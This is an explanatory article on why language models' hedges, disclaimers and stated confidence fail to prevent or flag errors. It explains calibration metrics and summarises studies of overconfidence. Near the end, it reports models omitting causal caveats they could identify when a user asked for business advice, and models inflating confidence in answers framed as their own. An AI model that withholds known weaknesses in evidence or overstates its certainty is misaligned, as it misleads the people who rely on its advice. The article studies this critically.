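# Why a language model's stated caution does not prevent errors in the same answer

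## What caution in an answer is and what it could do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. Their answers are fluent and sometimes wrong, and many of them carry a warning to that effect. The warning and the mistake can stand in the same paragraph. A question about the Eiffel Tower might bring this invented reply:

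> I may have some details wrong, so please check anything important. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair in Paris. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building overtook it.

In fact, the Chrysler Building overtook it. The warning was accurate, but the last sentence is still false, and a reader who does not know the history cannot tell from the warning which detail to look up.

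Caution here means any wording in or beside an answer that indicates the answer may be wrong. It is separate from the answer itself and from the decision to give that answer, though the three are easy to confuse. In the example, the wording is careful, but the answer is wrong and the chatbot gave it anyway. Changing the wording need not change the answer or the decision to give it.

### Text that runs in one direction

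A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's question and everything written so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give in compact form. For a question $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the product written out in full is

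$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$ Each factor is a token probability. No factor contains anything from later in the text. If the words "Empire State" come at steps 50 and 51 and a warning begins at step 60, the warning had no influence on the name of the building. It can qualify the name or contradict it, but the name stays.

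OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Sydney, then writes "Wait, no" and gives Canberra. The model can correct its answer only by adding more text. OpenAI grades this as a minor fault, better than leaving Sydney uncorrected and worse than writing Canberra at the start.

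Writing in this order can produce an error even when the same model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. In *Nash Equilibrium Text*, Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which famous city is the capital of Spain. It wrote that the city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain. When the researchers let each token change based on the tokens on both sides of it, "Barcelona" became "Madrid", and the probability of the full sentence rose by a factor of 1.26. GPT-2 had originally produced the city's name before the rest of the sentence existed. This is one sentence from a very weak model, and Jafari and colleagues point out that more probable text is not in general more accurate.

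A warning that comes before a claim, however, can shift the probabilities of the claim's tokens, because the model computes them from the earlier tokens, including the warning. The formula doesn't determine how large the shift is or whether it makes a true claim more likely, so only experiments can show this.

The position of caution also determines what it can be based on. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a probability of being right twice, once before working on a problem and once after answering it. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the written reasoning, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c = 1$ mean that the answer is correct. The early figure can estimate only $P(c=1 \mid x)$, the model's chance of solving the question. The late figure can estimate $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, the chance that this particular answer is right. Caution can therefore change an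 answer only if the model states it before there is an answer to assess.

This constraint is weaker in two kinds of system. Most leading models now write out a long stretch of reasoning before the final answer, and a doubt about a draft in that reasoning comes early enough to affect what follows. The final answer still can't be changed once it is written. Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revise the whole block. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked one such model from Google DeepMind how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come first and the reasoning after. By the fourth round of revision, the model's leading candidate was 9. Over the next three rounds, the reasoning filled in further along the block and the answer changed to 8, which is correct (the squares run from 21² =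 441 to 28² = 784). However, Engels and colleagues also saw early answers become fixed before the reasoning had settled. A long output also consists of several blocks, and the model can't revise a block once it has started the next.

### Hedges, disclaimers and stated confidence

A hedge is wording that marks doubt about a particular claim. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" when the model has a leading guess with a fair chance of being wrong. Hedges vary in strength, and readers do not agree closely on how strong each one is. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators scored sentences from 0 to 100 for the confidence they convey. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" received scores from 45 to 65, averaging 55. A sentence beginning "I'm positive" averaged 90. An unhedged statement about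 where two people first met averaged 78, so the absence of a hedge also conveys a level of confidence.

A disclaimer is a warning that does not vary with the answer. Microsoft's page of design examples, *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, reproduces one from the Gemini start screen of January 2025: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." OpenAI's help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, has a longer one, which includes the point that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong. A disclaimer that the company displays on the screen is not part of the model's output, and it cannot affect the answer unless someone also puts it into the prompt. A model can also write disclaimers, such as the first sentence of the Eiffel Tower reply, which would fit any other reply equally well.

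Stated confidence is the number or category a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "high". Research papers usually call it verbal or verbalized confidence. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of the text, so it is distinct from the token probabilities, which the model computes at every step and users normally never see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either one can track accuracy well while the other tracks it badly. Ordinary chatbot users will see hedges more often than numbers, at least if the models follow OpenAI's rules, which advise against percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.

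### Three ways caution could reduce harm

Doubt might improve an answer by prompting the model to take a further step first, such as a calculation or a search. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a question about the population of Paraguay. A reply from memory gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644. OpenAI prefers a reply that follows a web search and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, because the model's stored knowledge is probably out of date.

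The model might also withhold the answer, which researchers call abstention. The term includes asking the user for missing information. Another case in the Model Spec concerns the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". The hash is a string of 32 characters produced from the word by a fixed calculation, and a model cannot plausibly guess it. OpenAI approves of a reply that expresses doubt and recommends a tool for the calculation. It considers a wrong string with "I believe" in front of it a violation, and the same string without those words a worse one.

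A reader can treat caution in an answer as a reason to check it. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, while appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Caution can help with this only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones and the reader acts on it.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, hedging a wrong answer is better than stating it confidently, but withholding it is better still. Hedging also makes a right answer slightly worse, so hedging everything has a downside.

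### One hundred answers, thirty of them wrong

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A reader has time to check 40 of the answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

A disclaimer on all 100 answers leaves the 30 errors in place and doesn't show which answers contain them. The reader has to choose 40 answers to check at random and will find 12 errors on average, the same number as with no disclaimer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a hedge in every answer has the same defect. At most, a blanket warning might persuade someone to start checking.

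Now let the model attach "70% sure" to every answer instead. This is a perfect result by one common standard, calibration, which is agreement between confidence and frequency. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

so that of the answers given at 70%, about 70% are right. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

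$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. In the example, all 100 answers fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0 even though 30 answers are wrong. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, in which a model gives its average accuracy every time and so appears well calibrated but provides no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

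The Brier score is harder to satisfy with a constant. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If the model attaches "70% sure" to every answer, the 70 right answers contribute $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ each and the 30 wrong ones $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ each, for an average of 0.21. If it had attached "95% sure" to every answer, the ECE would have been 0.25 and the Brier score about 0.27. Lowering the stated confidence from 95% to 70% improves both measures a good deal without changing any answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can have a good calibration score and still produce many avoidable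 errors if its confidence never affects what it generates.

What the reader with 40 checks needs is a measure of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual choice is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. With ties counted as half a win,

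$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the confidence in the right answer and $s^-$ the confidence in the wrong one. When every answer comes with the same 70%, every bet is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin flip. It would be 0.5 at a constant 95% as well, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values and not on their size.

Next, if the model hedges 40 of its answers and states the other 60 plainly, and the hedged group includes 24 of the 30 errors, then 16 right answers have a hedge, 54 right answers have none, and 6 errors have none. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of these pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the hedge correctly identifies the error. Another 708 pairs are ties, because both answers have a hedge or neither does. With each tie counted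 as half, AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

The model has still given 30 wrong answers, and the hedges don't help a reader who ignores them. But a reader who uses the 40 checks on the hedged answers catches 24 errors, twice as many as by choosing answers at random, and keeps the 16 right answers that were hedged needlessly.

The ECE would miss this improvement altogether. Suppose the model replaced its hedges with "40% sure" and its plain statements with "90% sure", which are the actual accuracies of the two groups. The ECE would be 0, the same as for a constant 70%. The Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.15. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that this score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and for answers in groups $k$ of size $n_k$, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, the split is

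$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 however the model distributes its confidence, since it depends only on how many answers are wrong. The calibration term is zero for the constant 70% and for the two-level version alike. The whole gain of 0.06 is resolution, the extent to which the groups differ in accuracy.

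Finally, the model could withhold the 40 answers instead of hedging them. Users would then receive 60 answers, 6 of them wrong, so the error rate would fall from 30% to 10% without anyone having to check anything. They would also lose 16 right answers. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Withholding identifies errors no better than hedging, since it applies to the same 40 answers, but the system acts on the doubt so the reader doesn't have to. If the system sent those 40 questions to a search engine instead, it could correct up to 24 errors and lose none of the right answers, provided the search did not mislead it.

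Calibration figures for real models have to come mostly from separate research. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration in any of the reports.

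## How well stated confidence and hedges match accuracy

Researchers test whether a model's caution matches its accuracy either by asking it to give a numerical confidence with every answer or by collecting ordinary answers and noting which ones contain a hedge. Most of the evidence concerns numerical confidence because it is easier to score.

### Confidence on request

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability they gave to the word "true". This probability followed accuracy to some extent but was too high on very hard tasks. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, which also matched its accuracy fairly well. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked chat models for a number, without training them further, and found the numbers better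 calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the stated numbers were often too high, possibly because models copy the way people express certainty. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed worked better.

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability, since the same answer has a different probability after a different prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. They tested 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for token probability after a bare question and 0.76 after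 the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt reversed which measure ranked the answers better.

A claim that stated confidence does better or worse than token probability therefore means little unless the prompt is specified. The 0.70 is more informative for a user. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, these small models gave the right answer higher confidence more often than chance would, but in many pairs they did not.

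### Accuracy does not guarantee calibration

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. A quarter of the questions concern physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong result. The rest ask for a particular word from a well-known book, or for a fact that a model has no means of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model went through all the questions three times.

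The researchers scored the results with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% is right a quarter of the time and scores

$$0.25 \times (0.25-1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25-0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) did worse than that, although each answered more than half of the questions correctly. Their errors were stated with such high confidence that the penalty outweighed the benefit of being right more often.

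The table gives some of the scores. The last column is the score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy, $\bar{a}$, as its confidence. That score equals $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$, the uncertainty term of the Brier score.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
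| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, a place they give to Claude Opus 4.6. The two Brier scores are the same to three decimals, however, and both varied by more than the difference from run to run. The last column supports the conclusion better. Gemini's high accuracy would have brought it to 0.143 with no information about individual answers, and its stated confidence improved on this by 0.040. For Claude Opus 4.6 the improvement was 0.079, about twice as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make a still plainer pair. They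 were right almost equally often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities scored no better than a constant 69% would have.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating the same confidence for every answer. Nearly all its numbers were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and the high ones had little to do with whether the answer was right. Most of its overconfidence was on the physical and word-recall questions. On the unknowable ones it was slightly underconfident, like the best models, which tended to state 25% even though they guessed right more often than that. Questions that nobody could answer without having been there seem to be an easy case for caution, and the greater danger is overconfidence on questions that have a plausible answer.

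The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, did about as well as the top two models. Only one person answered the 200 questions, so the result is useful as a reference point but doesn't estimate how well people in general would do.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely between sets. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was a fabrication. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest models were underconfident.

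Different sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. They told the model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the probability that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. For a guess $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, about a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, it is

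$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. A wider margin adds more terms to the sum, so the question becomes easier while everything else about it stays the same.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the real probability rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46, so the models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it, in both people and models, to confidence being a noisy measure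 of accuracy, which makes it respond less to difficulty than accuracy does.

An average such as "9 points overconfident" therefore depends on the test as much as on the models. Harder questions would have given a larger figure, and easier ones might have shown underconfidence instead. A stated 80% is most likely to be too high when the question is hard, and the user may not be able to tell that the question is hard.

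In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed conjectures that were already settled or not clearly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which amounts to about 54 solutions. It solved 9, or 10.3%, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

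The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with an estimate of 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could use the ranking and ignore the percentages. The size of the gap between the estimates and the solve rate is partly due to the design, which included only conjectures with estimates above 50%. If estimates contain random error, many will pass that cutoff because they were too high. The model also gave its estimates before it started work, so they are weak evidence of how sure it would have been of a finished proof.

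### What reasoning models change

Five of the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. On LifeEval, their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and they were right 54.2% of the time. The other six models averaged 66.5% confidence and were right 52.8% of the time. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by less than 2 points in the reasoning models and by more than 7 in the others.

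This is a large improvement in calibration with almost no change in accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the two groups contain different models, and several in the second group are smaller or older. LifeEval also suits explicit working, because a model can estimate the spread of ages at death step by step, whereas there is no comparable calculation for recalling who wrote an obscure book.

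ffrench-Constant and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they ran the same model, GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. The differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they suggest that some reasoning helps and that more adds little. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) even puts forward the opposite hypothesis for long reasoning. As the working grows, it becomes more consistent with itself, and the model might then state higher confidence whether or not the conclusion is right.

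### How much the form of the request matters

Language models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly repeat a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give a whole-number confidence rating with each answer to questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 on 42.1% of the questions, and 85% of those answers were right. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

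Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first in the comparison by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Here it came fifth of six on how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task. The two studies used different questions and different prompts, so it is impossible to tell which accounts for the change. A calibration ranking from a single test should therefore carry little weight.

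Dai and Wang then changed only the scale. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, every model's ratings became somewhat more informative. On a measure where 1 means confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings still crowded near the top instead of spreading over the new range, as one would expect if models are simply likely to write certain round numbers.

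More recent models differ widely in how they state confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had flagship models from six companies answer 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers confidence scores between 90 and 100. The scores averaged 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale, and its answers in the same range had an average score of 94.5 and were right 94.8% of the time. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, Fable 5's answers in that range had an average score of 93.5 and were right 88.9% of the time. Only one of the six answers it scored below 60 was right.

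The grading software rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", so the overconfidence is probably smaller than it looks. Under the original grading, 72% of the six models' wrong answers in the harder condition had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, the share was about half. Even at that lower share, a reader who trusted the stated confidence would accept many wrong answers.

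*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats stated confidence scores that cluster at the top of the scale as a failed measurement rather than poor calibration. If nearly every answer gets the same score, no later adjustment of the scores can identify which answers deserved less confidence.

Words may convey uncertainty more accurately than numbers, at least for one small model. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles in which the evidence either settled the answer or left it open. For example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out only one of them, so the model should say that the pencil "might be" in the blue box, not that it "is". On the same open puzzles, the model wrongly stated the answer as certain in 14% of cases when it completed such a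 sentence in its own words, and gave a definite answer in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of cases, though this test was strict because a 4 would have counted as uncertain.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models stated on average 18 points more for the answer presented as their own, though the text was identical. The difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. Calibration was better when the answer appeared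 to come from the user, so a developer can reduce these models' overconfidence by moving the answer into the user's message.

Small changes of wording have less effect. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of the same request, and the model's stated confidence barely changed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale, the key term ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the choice between numbers and verbal categories. The stability of the stated confidence was 0.913 under these changes, compared with 0.986 when other parts of the prompt varied.

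### Hedges that nobody asked for

A model that gives sensible confidence estimates when asked may still express no doubt in its ordinary answers. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models. With a standard prompt, none of the five hedged any answer, including answers that changed when the researchers asked the same question again.

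In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked for unprompted hedges in five more recent open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two generations of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). They used 142 factual questions, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist subjects or common misconceptions, each in two forms. The full form might ask which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The reduced form left out his name ("Of which tribe was this chief?"), but the answer key stayed the same. A model given the reduced form should ask who is meant or at least show that it is guessing.

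Two of the researchers sorted the answers into three levels by their wording. They counted answers with "I think" or "might" as hedged, answers with "definitely" as assertive, and everything between as qualified. The qualified level included answers with words like "likely" as well as plain statements with no marker.

When the name or other reference was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. The error rate among the remaining answers was 52.0%, up from 39.1% for the full questions. In only 27 of these 471 answers did the models state what they had assumed or mention the missing reference before answering.

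Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. The other unhedged ones were qualified, mostly in the same tone as the models' right answers.

Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were about two and a half times higher for a wrong answer (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Even so, hedging was only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

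These figures fit together because hedges were rare. If a random wrong answer is paired with a random right one, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer has one in 8%. The other 70% are ties, where both or neither have a hedge, so hedging doesn't show which answer is wrong. Adding half of the ties to the 22% gives 0.57, close to the published value for all three levels. When only one answer has a hedge, it is the wrong one almost three times out of four.

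The percentages imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. About 17 had a hedge, and 11 of those were wrong. A reader who checked the 17 hedged answers would therefore find 11 errors, compared with 7 or 8 from checking 17 answers at random. This helps, but 33 errors would remain among the 83 unhedged answers, so a reader who assumed those answers were safe would be worse off than one who ignored hedges.

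When questions were missing information, the models guessed more and were wrong more often, but they did not clearly hedge their errors more. Wrong answers contained a hedge in 27.3% of cases for the reduced questions and 22.3% for the full questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

Both hedged and unhedged answers were also less reliable than they would have sounded. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, annotators rated hedged sentences as expressing about 55% confidence and unhedged ones 78%. In the data of Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones about 60%. The comparison is rough because the annotators rated different sentences, and the questions in Sadi and colleagues' data were harder than most that users ask.

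Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible. They tested no closed commercial models. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, and the models answered these incorrectly more than 90% of the time.

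The two raters at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge (0.498 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Before the analysis, the researchers also relabelled 247 replies that only asked for clarification or refused, nearly all of which the raters had marked as errors, and they published every change. The main result, that most errors had no hedge, is large enough that it would hold even with many scoring errors of this kind. The AUROC of 0.56 is less certain as a precise value, because the scale put "likely" in the same category as a flat statement, and a finer scale might have shown a stronger link between hedging and accuracy.

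### Whether a hedge reflects the model's own confidence

A hedge can fail to match accuracy because the model's confidence is wrong, or because the words do not match the confidence. To separate these, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. Yona and colleagues used consistency. They took an answer $A$, had the model answer the same question $k = 20$ more times, and counted contradictions:

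$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

In one study, researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of 20 new answers to the same question that did not contradict it. If 15 contradicted it, confidence was 0.25. They then scored how well this confidence matched how decisive the original answer sounded. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1. When instructed to hedge whenever they were uncertain, the models often hedged on answers they repeated every time, while giving inconsistent answers without a hedge. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets of questions, and most were below 0.6.

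That score depends on how people understand hedges. A model might use "perhaps" in a way no human would but still use it consistently, so a user could learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each expression, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by consistency, over all sentences that contained it. For example, a model's average for "I think" might be 0.7 on a given subject. They then checked whether the averages held for new questions.

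On new questions from the same set it held fairly well, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16. On a different set the error was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned from one subject how often GPT-5 is right when it says "probably" would therefore be off by about a quarter of the scale in another.

The different hedges also had similar values within each set, so the choice between "possibly" and "probably" conveyed little. Models appeared to rank expressions in a consistent order across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for one small Qwen model. Larger models were more stable across subjects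 but did not distinguish more finely between hedges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had among the smallest errors, but its hedges were so close in value that there was little room for error.

The prompt in this experiment told the models to hedge when uncertain, at most once per sentence, so spontaneous hedges might behave differently. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of confidence, and it does not measure accuracy. A model that repeats the same mistake 20 times counts as fully confident, and stating the mistake without a hedge would count as faithful.

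### Less caution when the user wants advice

A model that can describe a weakness in evidence may do so in some tasks but not others. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) used six business scenarios to study whether models warn that a correlation does not prove a cause. In one scenario, a firm cut its report-writing time by 40% after adopting AI, but it had also reorganised its workflow, so the AI may not have caused the reduction. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received every scenario ten times with a request for academic scrutiny and ten times with a request for management advice.

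An answer counted as cautious only if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as another change that happened at the same time. A phrase like "please consider carefully" did not count. Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's answers were cautious under the academic request, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% under the practical request.

The contrast comes partly from the prompts, because the academic one explicitly told the model to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, which made it likely to discuss causes. The low rates of caution in practical advice are more informative, because the evidence was equally weak and a manager who acts on the advice bears the consequences. Almost all the cautious answers to practical requests came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. In the other five, the user wanted a proposal,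 a first step or help with explaining the benefits, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this split only afterwards, so it is a hypothesis to test in a better-balanced experiment.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. Okumura scored 50 of its practical answers by hand, without seeing the automatic scores, and agreed with 90% of them.

A second experiment followed each practical answer with a message asking the model to reconsider its judgment from the perspective of causal relationships, without mentioning any particular flaw in the evidence. Afterwards, 73.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were cautious, and the other models' rates ranged from 93.3% to 100%. The models could therefore identify the problem in most cases, but had left it out of their original advice, which a user might have taken to a management meeting.

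## How a model produces the confidence it states

A model that attaches "80%" to an answer could have produced the figure in two ways. It might work the figure out when asked for it, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it might have assessed the answer before being asked, and then report that result. The stated number would look the same either way, so researchers measure what happens inside models whose weights are public, then alter it and see whether the stated confidence changes.

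### Activations and how researchers test them

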